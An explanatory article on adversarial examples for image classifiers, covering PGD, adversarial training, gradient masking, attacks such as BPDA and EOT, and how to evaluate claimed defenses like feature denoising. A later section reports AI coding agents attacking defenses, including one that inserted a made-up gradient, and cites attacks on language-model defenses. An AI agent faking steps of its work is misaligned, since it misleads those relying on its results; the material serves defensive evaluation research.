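# Network modules built to resist adversarial examples, and how to test whether they do

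## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and hidden gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly gives the altered picture a different label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this failure in deep networks in 2013, and researchers have since proposed many remedies.

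Many of those remedies are modules, meaning a layer, activation function, output layer or input stage that a designer adds to an image classifier, or swaps into it, to make the network resist such inputs by construction. Almost all the evidence that such a module works consists of attacks that failed against it. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack was bad at finding one, and a good deal of published work has confused the two.

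### The attacker's limits

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense. The attacker usually wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but sometimes wants a particular one (a targeted attack). Usually the attacker may alter every pixel value, but none by more than a limit called epsilon, which is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, epsilon is commonly 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

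The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the network's structure and weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not the distribution behind them. They concede that the per-pixel limit matches real threats poorly, but it makes the question precise, and a network that fails under small per-pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

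### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the way small input changes add up in a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 move it in the same direction, for a total of about 0.96. If the correct class led by less than that, the label flips.

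The shift equals epsilon times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image even though the per-pixel limit stays the same. Random noise of the same strength typically causes a shift of about 0.017 here, some 55 times smaller, because its contributions mostly cancel. A network can therefore tolerate heavy noise and still be fooled by a deliberate change that looks no worse.

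A deep network has no single list of weights, as a linear model does, so an attack can use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is a number that is large when the network's output is wrong, and its gradient with respect to the input gives the direction to change each pixel to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size epsilon along the sign of this gradient. It treats the network as linear near the input, which is only roughly right for deep networks. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and the network bends more along the attack direction than along random ones. This is a reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

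### PGD and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts at a random point within epsilon of the image and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

where x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π clips any pixel that has strayed beyond epsilon back to the limit.

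The same attack serves for training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to resist that attack. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD and then updates the weights on the altered images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers.

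On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under attacks at epsilon 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for the seven-step PGD used in its training, and 45.8% for twenty-step PGD. Small networks trained this way predicted one class for every image, while wider ones did better. A module that adds parameters may therefore help simply by making the network bigger.

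### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack within epsilon. In the figures above, it dropped by ten points when only the attack changed. A later, stronger set of attacks reduced the same defense's robust accuracy to 44.04%. An image counts as robust if the attack fails on it, even though another allowed change might have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

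Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalized this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the average loss at the worst point near each image, while the measured risk is the average loss at the points a given attack finds. They call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack. Sampling error can make an ordinary test result too high or too low, and it shrinks as more images are tested. Obscurity can only make the measured risk too low, and testing more images doesn't reduce it. Proof methods can give an upper bound on the true risk, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that they mostly need a network designed to suit the proof.

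### Gradient masking

A designer can raise a model's measured robustness without removing any adversarial examples, by making the gradient useless to the attacker. This is called gradient masking. For example, suppose the designer rounds the linear score to three decimals before outputting it. The rounded score is constant except for tiny jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. But rounding changes the score by at most 0.0005, while the attacker can change it by 0.96, so nearly every adversarial example remains.

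An attacker can estimate the hidden gradients with finite differences. The attacker picks a random pattern of plus and minus signs, adds 0.01 times that pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the two rounded scores. The scores typically differ by about 0.011, or eleven rounding steps, which is enough to estimate a slope. Probing one pixel at a time would fail, because a difference of 0.0002 mostly vanishes in the rounding. Trained networks behave the same way. In the experiments of *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), an attack without gradients beat an iterated gradient attack on networks with one-bit weights and activations.

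Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which a defense's own design hides the gradient into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains an operation such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The gradient for one random draw describes a network that will have changed by the next evaluation.
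- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from modules that run a long loop, such as an optimization inside the network. Unrolled, the loop is a very deep network, and the product of its many derivatives shrinks to nothing or blows up.

Gradient masking can also occur in networks with no unusual layers. The gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network's confidence in the true class approaches 1, and becomes exactly zero when floating-point arithmetic rounds that confidence to 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in one published CIFAR-10 defense, which kept 79.67% accuracy under a PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the gradient usable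 again. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same zero gradients in plain networks trained on images of voting ballots.

Athalye and colleagues checked for masking in the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks, each within the threat model chosen in the original paper, broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits. One of the six was a detection method that its proposers had said they did not intend as a defense. The two papers whose claims stood both used forms of adversarial training. Nine papers from one conference is a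 small sample, but all had passed peer review, and several had reported their own adaptive attacks (attacks designed against the particular defense).

### Attacks that get past a hidden gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get around shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real module on the forward pass, so the network's output is genuine, and uses a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. If the module cleans up an image and returns something close to it, the identity function works as the substitute. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of bits, so that 0.66 on ten levels becomes 1111110000. Their substitute was a clipped ramp for each bit. The encoding on its own had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its proposers' attack, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. BPDA steps are less exact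 than true gradient steps, so the attack often needs more of them. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well makes the attack much weaker or useless. BPDA does not break every defense. In *Keep It Real*, a 2025 study of defenses that compress and rebuild the image, one compression model appeared robust to attacks that used its own gradients but failed under BPDA, while two models that rebuild more realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

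Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker draws the module's random numbers n times, computes a gradient for each draw and steps along the average:

$$\bar g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x L(x, y; r_k)$$

Here L(x, y; r_k) is the loss of the network under the k-th draw of its random numbers. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which drops units at random. Another ICLR 2018 defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its proposers had tested it with an attack that used a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the example in all ten trials.

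In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target, so the attack doesn't use the defended network's gradient. Its strength depends on the source network. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 86.0% accuracy on examples from a copy with ordinary training, but 64.2% on examples from an independently trained robust copy. The direct white-box attack left 50.0%. A white-box attack should be the strongest because its attacker knows the most, so a transfer attack that lowers accuracy further indicates a problem with the gradient. For example, an adversarially trained thermometer network kept 80% accuracy under its proposers' own white-box attack, but only 67% on examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network. Transfer accuracy below white-box accuracy therefore reveals gradient masking, but high transfer accuracy is weak evidence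 of robustness. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

Query attacks use only the network's outputs. Score-based attacks use the class scores to estimate a slope from finite differences, as with the rounded score above. Uesato and colleagues adapted SPSA, an older optimization method of this type, and reduced the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero under attack. Hard-label attacks use only the final label and move along the boundary between classes, which takes many more queries. A failed query attack does not prove that a network is robust. Carlini and colleagues warned that randomized networks often defeat these attacks, and some recent defenses are designed to stop them. The defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses a fixed rule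 to distort the direction estimated from score queries, so averaging over many queries does not remove the error.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines several of these ideas into a fixed test with nothing to tune. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based query attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models, and the gap was more than ten points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimal test for new defenses. The public leaderboard RobustBench accordingly lists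 each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

### What a module has to show

A module that fails on its own may still add robustness to adversarial training, and most designers also propose that combination. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy under attack of 80% at epsilon 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% they list for adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the network had been trained against a weak attack. PixelDefend, another of the nine, cleans images with a generative model, and it did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen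 later defenses and found many such combinations less robust than adversarial training alone.

Any module may make an adversarially trained network more robust or may only make the attack fail. To tell which, we need a matched baseline (the same network trained the same way without the module) and an attack that works on both.

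## The checks to run on a claimed defense, in order

An evaluator with a matched baseline and a candidate attack still has to run the checks in order, because an early mistake, such as an attack that skips the module, invalidates every later result. Carlini and colleagues included a long checklist in their 2019 guide, and each item would have exposed the flaw in several real evaluations. They told readers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defense could probably satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, does not satisfy them all.

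### Fix the claim, then the comparison

The first step is to write down the threat model and the accuracy the network should keep under it, because without both, no experiment can refute the claim. An attack also has to stay within the threat model to refute the claim. For example, if a designer claims robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm (the straight-line length of the change) of up to 1.5, finding adversarial examples under a small per-pixel limit instead is useful but does not refute that claim.

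The evaluator also needs the designers' code and trained weights. When Athalye and colleagues analyzed the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them.

The next check is a comparison with a matched baseline, which can use an inert block in place of the module so that both networks are the same size. The evaluator should report clean accuracy for both networks, since a module can gain robust accuracy by losing clean accuracy. Rival defenses should be represented by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured since publication. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack left 80%, the comparison should use 80%. Because network A may do better against one attack and network B against another, each network's score should count only the images it classifies correctly under every attack.

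### Attack the whole network, and keep pushing

The attack has to include the module, using BPDA if the module's own gradient isn't useful. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the complete defense, or something close to it, as part of their method on seven of the thirteen defenses they tested. They avoided extra loss terms where they could, because each one makes the attack harder to optimize and debug.

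Then the evaluator increases the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy again, the attack had not converged and the earlier accuracy figure was too high. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a sensible threat model doesn't limit attackers to a small number of steps. Carlini and colleagues cite one case that needed a million steps. They also suggest at least ten random starting points.

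The evaluation should also raise epsilon far beyond the claimed limit, because the highest possible robust accuracy is known at large values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 8/255 is about 0.03. At epsilon 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray. A deterministic network gives that gray image one label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, cannot exceed 10%. At epsilon 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so accuracy must be zero. If measured accuracy levels off at 40% as epsilon grows, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist, and its results at 8/255 can't be trusted either.

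A success rate that falls as epsilon grows also indicates a faulty attack, because a larger epsilon still allows every smaller change. So does an iterated attack that does no better than a single FGSM step. In that case, the step size may be too large, or the gradient may be useless away from the starting image. Plotting the loss at each step for one image often shows which.

### Attack without the gradient

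If a transfer or query attack beats the gradient attack, the network is probably masking its gradient, and the gradient attack needs to be fixed. The evaluator should compare the attacks on each image as well as on average. Even when the gradient attack does better on average, a cluster of images that only the query attack can break shows where the gradient attack is failing.

The obvious source of transfer examples for testing a module is the same network without the module. The attack works normally on that network, so it can produce examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence, which are the most likely to transfer. An adversarially trained network is another good source.

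Query attacks can need large budgets, and more than 100,000 queries is not unusual, compared with the 5,000 in AutoAttack's Square Attack. A module that rounds or thresholds the class scores can defeat a score-based attack by accident, so the set should include at least one hard-label attack. Random noise is also worth trying, with a few hundred thousand samples on a hundred or so images. It is a very weak attack, so if it finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, PGD was not working.

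### Switch things off

If a defense relies on randomness, the evaluator should fix the random numbers to a single draw and attack again. The network is then deterministic, and the attack ought to succeed. If it still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, quite possibly a bug. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see how quickly the success rate falls.

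Designers often make other changes to a network to offset the module's side effects. Nobody claims that these changes make the network robust on their own, so if it still resists the attack with the module removed and the changes kept, the changes are breaking the attack. If the module has a strength setting, turning it down should make the network vulnerable again.

### Choose a loss that means misclassification

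A higher loss does not always bring an attack closer to a wrong label, although evaluators usually assume it does. The assumption can fail even for cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With three classes, for example, there may be a point near the image where the true class gets probability 0.34 and the others get 0.33 each, so the loss is 1.08 but the label is still right. At another point, the true class gets 0.45 and one wrong class gets 0.55, so the loss is only 0.80 but the label is wrong. An attack that maximized the loss perfectly would pick the first point, and the evaluator would wrongly count the image as robust.

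Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and inconsistent losses came up in five of their thirteen cases. The largest wrong-class score minus the true-class score is consistent, since it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Another option is to run a targeted attack toward each wrong class. Cross-entropy works well enough on most ordinary networks, but the risk of an inconsistent loss is greater with modules that change how scores become a label, for instance by voting among several networks or rejecting some inputs.

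### Write an attack for this module

The last step, which standard tools can't do, is to read the paper and the code, guess why the original attacks might have failed, and try the simplest attack that would work if the guess is right. Complicated defenses often depend on one or two parts, and an attack on those parts alone can be both simpler and stronger. A new attack also needs to be tested on a network known to be weak, because it is easy to write an attack that never works.

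A defense can perform much worse when the attacker knows about the module. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression as protection for AI agents that view web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA through it. The sample was small, but the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

Tramèr and colleagues followed this process for thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. They chose papers that covered different ideas, including k-winners-take-all activations and error-correcting output codes, and reported results for every defense they first selected. All thirteen lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, and most ended up no better than a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen design teams acknowledged that the attacks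 worked, and the other didn't reply.

The study is worrying because nearly all of these papers had already reported adaptive attacks. The share of defense papers that did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to about a third in 2018, and to nearly all by 2020. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and run it on theirs without asking what needed to change. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques (gradient descent, BPDA, EOT and query attacks) and put their effort into the loss and into working out which part of each defense mattered. They concluded that the evidence for the underlying ideas was inadequate, not that the ideas are worthless.

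### How masking spoils adversarial training

Many designers add adversarial training after their defense is broken, but a module that hides gradients can undermine that training. Adversarial training finds its examples by following the network's own gradient. With the rounded linear score, PGD stays at its random starting point, so the supposedly worst-case training images are just images with random noise. The training loss looks fine even though the network has learned almost nothing about resisting effective attacks.

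Adversarial training minimizes the loss on whatever images PGD returns. It can lower that loss by moving the class boundaries away from the images or by making PGD search in the wrong direction, and the objective does not favor the first. If a module makes it easy to misdirect PGD, training can lower the loss without adding robustness.

Combining a module with adversarial training can give less robustness than adversarial training alone if the training attack is weak against the module, as happened with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in three of the thirteen defenses they tested. The remedy is to train against the attack that breaks the module, using BPDA inside the training loop if necessary, and then compare the result with the equally trained baseline. The final test should also include attacks not used in training, since a network can overfit to one attack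 by masking the gradients that attack relies on.

### A smooth front end that fooled AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a harmless-looking module, a small convolutional denoising network placed in front of an image classifier. It has no rounding, randomness or long loop, and it includes a skip connection, which carries the input past the layers and usually helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The front end stayed close to the identity function, so clean accuracy hardly changed.

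They then built randomized ensembles, each of which picks one of three such networks at random for every prediction or gradient. The results below are for ResNet-18, a common classifier, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, attacked with epsilon 8/255 on 500 test images.

| Network | Clean | 50-step PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
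| With front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random ensemble, each with front end | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops only the gradient attack, and the random choice of network stops only query attacks. Square Attack proposes a change to the input and keeps it if the scores improve, but when each query may reach a different network, most of the difference between two scores can come from switching networks. PGD still beats the plain ensemble because its three networks share an architecture, so one change tends to fool all of them. With both parts in place, neither kind of attack works well, though the network is still almost completely vulnerable.

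A smooth function that barely alters the image can still hide the gradient, because a small change in value can come with a large change in slope. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign nearly half the time. Boytsov and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Their gradients contained no missing or infinite values, and only 10–30% were small, as in a plain network, but the extreme values were often ten to a hundred times larger than in the plain network. An evaluator who only checked that the gradient was not zero would have found nothing wrong. BPDA succeeds because it ignores the front end's slope and uses the classifier's gradient at the original image.

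Their most striking result came from classifiers that had already had adversarial training at epsilon 2/255. With front ends and a random ensemble, accuracy at epsilon 8/255 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack together was 90.8%, compared with 94.4% on clean images. The adaptive attack ran AutoAttack's gradient attacks on the classifier without its front end and fed the resulting images to the full ensemble, which got 18.2% of them right. With classifiers trained at 8/255, accuracy was 80.2% under the original attacks and 45.2% under the adaptive one. A different set of three-network ensembles, also trained at 8/255 but without front ends, scored 47% under AutoAttack, so there is no sign that the front end added robustness.

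The usual warning sign, a black-box attack that beats the gradient attacks, had almost vanished in the 2/255 ensemble. Adding Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%, well within the margin of error. The sign returned when the randomness was removed. For a single network with its front end, the gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy and Square Attack left 41.0%. In ordinary adversarially trained networks, the gradient attack was stronger, as expected. PGD left 42% accuracy on a ResNet-18, while a version that estimated the gradient from queries left 53%. The epsilon test also flagged the front-end models, whose accuracy stayed above zero even at epsilon 1.

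AutoAttack's handling of random networks makes this worse. When it detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning to use a special version, which averages gradients over random draws but has no query attack. A network can also be random by accident, if someone leaves dropout (a training feature that switches off random units) on at test time.

### How much of this a machine can do

Tramèr and colleagues stressed that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble supports this if automation means running a fixed set of attacks. That evidence doesn't extend to AI agents that read a defense's code and write their own attack, because they can adapt to what they find.

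Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well such agents do. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 diverse defenses with public code, but could get only 46 running after a few hours' work on each. Those 46 papers gave 51 real implementations, to which they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it reduces accuracy to below half the clean accuracy, with the standard epsilon for each dataset.

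Their agent had to run each defense, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and then extend that step to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that test, the agent ran 31 of the 51 defenses, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM working on 13 and broke 11. In one case it replaced a difficult operation with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agent also never found the fix for defenses whose obfuscated gradients pointed in a useless direction.

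Agents did better on the version of the benchmark that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at ICML a few months later. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and several agents together broke 37%. On the simplified set the agents together broke 87%, so success on tidy teaching code is a poor guide to success on research code. The highest achievable score is unclear because the benchmark includes a few forms of adversarial training, which may keep more than half their clean accuracy against any attack. Some defenses also had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, although giving the agent the attack paper did not help much.

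Later work on language models suggests that agents have improved. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 attack methods and a fixed computing budget, and the agents devised new attack algorithms. Against one defended model, the best of these succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The paper proposes such a search as the minimum standard for testing any defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which describes successful attacks on twelve language-model defenses, still recommends human attackers as part of a full evaluation. Neither result carries over directly to image classifiers, where an agent has to get past a hidden gradient.

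An agent is therefore useful for the first attack on a module, but the evaluator shouldn't rely on it alone. A run in the 2025 preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. If the agent produces adversarial images within epsilon, anyone can confirm the break by running the network on them. If it fails, the most likely reasons are old code or a masked gradient, and the evaluator still has to write the attack by hand.

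## Checking the gain over an equally trained network: feature denoising and channel selection

Adversarial training makes almost any large enough network somewhat robust, so it is easy to credit a module with robustness that came from the training. Comparing against a matched baseline, an equally trained network without the module, guards against this mistake. The comparison matters most for modules that change a network's internal features and leave the gradient usable, because ordinary attacks work on them and the disputed gain is a few points of accuracy.

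Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known module of this kind in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Their careful controls show how the gain changes with the baseline and the attack.

### How a denoising block works

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers, one per channel. Each channel responds to some visual pattern. Xie and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, to compare the maps for a clean photograph of a digital clock with those for an adversarial copy that the network labeled a space heater. The large values were mostly on the object in the clean image, but in the adversarial copy they also appeared across the background. The change to the pixels was small, but its effect on the features grew from layer to layer.

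This evidence is visual because adding a block to a network changes the scale of all its features, and Xie and colleagues found no good way to compare the amount of noise in two different networks.

Their block has three steps:

1. A denoising operation replaces the features at each position with an average over other positions.
2. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position, using learned weights.
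3. A skip connection adds the result to the block's original input.

The best denoising operation in their tests was non-local means, which averages over the whole map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here x_i is the list of channel values at position i, y_i is the denoised version, f measures how similar two positions are, and C(x) normalizes the sum. Positions that resemble i therefore count for more. In the Gaussian version, f is

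$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^{T}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}$$

where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions, d is the number of channels, and C(x) is the sum of all the f values, so the weights add up to 1. This is nearly the same calculation as the self-attention in language models. The dot-product version uses f = x_i · x_j and divides by the number of positions. It needs no extra parameters.

For example, suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels. The first channel holds a signal of 2 at every position, and the second holds noise that alternates between +1 and −1. With Gaussian weights, and leaving out θ and φ, each position weights itself and the other position with the same noise at 0.40 each, and the remaining two at 0.10 each. The weighted average keeps the signal at 2 and reduces the noise from 1 to 0.61. If the 1×1 convolution passes this through unchanged, adding the skip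 connection gives a signal of 4 and noise of 1.61, so the noise falls from 50% of the signal to 40%. A plain average over all four positions would remove the noise completely here, but in a real image it would also blur differences between parts of the picture.

Xie and colleagues also tried three simpler operations that cover only a small neighborhood, such as 3×3 positions. The bilateral filter uses the same similarity weights as non-local means, the mean filter weights all neighbors equally, and the median filter takes the middle value in each channel.

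### The gain on ImageNet

The tests used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues added four blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each of its four stages, and trained it the same way as a plain ResNet-152. The training attack was 30-step PGD with an epsilon of 16 on a 256-step brightness scale, aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. Training the plain ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

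The white-box test attacked all 50,000 validation images, again with a random target class for each. Any wrong label counted against the network, not just the target. With 10 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 52.5% without the blocks and 55.7% with them. With 2,000 steps, it was 39.2% without them and 42.6% with them. The gain was 3.2 points in the short attack and 3.4 in the long one, so it did not come from stopping the attack too early. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made little further difference.

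Clean accuracy rose by about as much, from 62.3% to 65.3%. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. With a 2,000-step attack, this share was 62.9% for the baseline and 65.2% with the blocks. With a 10-step attack, the two shares were only about one point apart. Much of the gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from the network classifying images better in general, at least after adversarial training.

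Other baselines would have made the blocks look far better. In their abstract, Xie and colleagues compare the 55.7% with 27.9% for the previous best method, adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial copy. That is a difference of 27.8 points, but the plain ResNet-152 was already 24.6 points ahead of the earlier method because of a different architecture and better adversarial training. A plain ResNet-101 scored 49.7%, so moving to a ResNet-152 added 2.8 points, almost as much as the blocks did. Comparing the denoising network with a ResNet-101 would have shown a gain of 6.0 points.

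### Denoising or extra parameters?

A denoising block adds weights as well as an averaging step, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that bigger networks benefit more from adversarial training. Xie and colleagues used two controls to separate the effects. The first was a "null" block, which keeps the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but does no denoising. It has the same number of parameters as the blocks with mean, median or dot-product averaging. The second control added four standard ResNet bottleneck blocks, which turns a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-164.

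Under white-box PGD with up to 100 steps, the bottleneck blocks helped, but less than any kind of denoising block. The null block also did worse than every kind of denoising block, including those with the same number of parameters. The averaging therefore improved robustness beyond what extra weights provided, at least against this attack.

Averaging alone was not enough, though. When Xie and colleagues removed the 1×1 convolution from the Gaussian block, robust accuracy fell from 45.5% to 36.8% against a 100-step attack. Against a 10-step attack it fell from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below the network with no blocks. Without the skip connection, the network failed to train. They argue that averaging also removes useful signal, so the network needs a way to combine the averaged features with the originals.

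### Black-box attacks and the 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues then attacked the networks with the five best entries from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. These attacks had no access to the networks' weights, and their epsilon was 32, twice the value used in training. An image counted as robust only if the network classified all five altered versions correctly. The defense that won the competition scored 0.04% on this test.

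The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, the null block 44.1%, dot-product non-local means 46.2% and the Gaussian version 46.4%. The null block therefore accounts for about a third of the dot-product version's gain. The mean, median and bilateral filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null block, even though they had beaten it under white-box attack. Adding a Gaussian block after every residual block, instead of four in total, raised the score to 49.5%. There was no null network of the same size to compare it with, so some of the further gain may be due to size.

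A similar network won the defense track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). It correctly classified 50.6% of the images in a secret, ImageNet-like set against every one of the 48 attackers, while the runner-up scored 40.8% and every other entry scored under 10%. This is strong evidence for the whole system but weak evidence for the denoising blocks, because the winning entry used a different architecture, a ResNeXt-101, rival teams had trained their networks in their own ways, and nobody entered the same network without denoising.

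Without adversarial training, the blocks had little effect on clean accuracy. The plain ResNet-152 scored 78.91%, with repeat runs differing by up to 0.05 points, and every variant, including the null and bottleneck controls, scored within about 0.2 points of it. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the blocks have a special advantage for adversarial images. But they tested these networks only on clean images, so the result doesn't show whether denoising adds any robustness to ordinary training.

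### The same networks under untargeted attack

Attacks are harder when the target class is chosen at random, because most of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes look nothing like the object in the image. An attack that must make the network label a terrier as a fire engine may fail where one that can use another breed of dog would succeed. Under the threat model for most defenses, any wrong label is a success for the attacker, so the random-target accuracies are probably far too high.

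Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran the untargeted version on the first 1,000 ImageNet test images. Their attack maximized the best wrong-class score minus the true-class score, and the wrong class could change from step to step. They attacked the networks that Xie and colleagues had published, both with and without the blocks. They also trained their own ResNet-152 in both versions at a smaller epsilon of 4/255, with a smooth activation function. Their results complete the comparison:

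| Attack | Without blocks | With blocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target, 10 steps, epsilon 16 | 52.5% | 55.7% | +3.2 |
| Random target, 2,000 steps, epsilon 16 | 39.2% | 42.6% | +3.4 |
| Five black-box attackers, epsilon 32 | 43.1% | 46.4% | +3.3 |
| Untargeted, epsilon 16, published networks | 6.3% | 7.5% | +1.2 |
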